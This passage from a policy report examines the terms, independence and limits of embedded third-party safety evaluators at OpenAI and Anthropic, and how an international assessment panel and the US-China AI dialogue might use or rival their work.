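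| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable, and to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An assessment body needs that explanation to judge how much weight to give Apollo's findings.

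The other arrangements vary. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

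In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. The limits on Apollo's questions and interviews support his criticism.

The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. The companies choose them, and nobody has settled how to fund their work in the long run. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for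 how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

These arrangements still make the scenario less bleak. Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would collect sensitive information from companies and pass on what they could safely publish. Evaluators now do part of that job. An international panel could use their reports even if the companies refused to speak to it, and the US government could not easily dismiss evidence from a practice it had encouraged.

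But the agreements are between a company and its evaluators, so the panel cannot choose the questions or see the redacted material. The companies could also narrow or end the access, and their evaluators' reports will not cover Chinese developers. An assessment body could ask the evaluators to use a common report format, answer the same basic questions and state what they could not check. It would then have a better chance of comparing companies, and readers would notice if evaluators lost access they had been given for an earlier report.

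In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a further exchange due by November, Axios reported. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue could help the two governments share warnings that neither would give a UN panel. It could also become a rival forum, because most leading developers are based in the two countries and the governments need not publish what they tell each other. An independent assessment would still be useful to both, since each has reason to doubt the other's account of its own systems. For other countries, it may be the only account of the risks that neither government controls.
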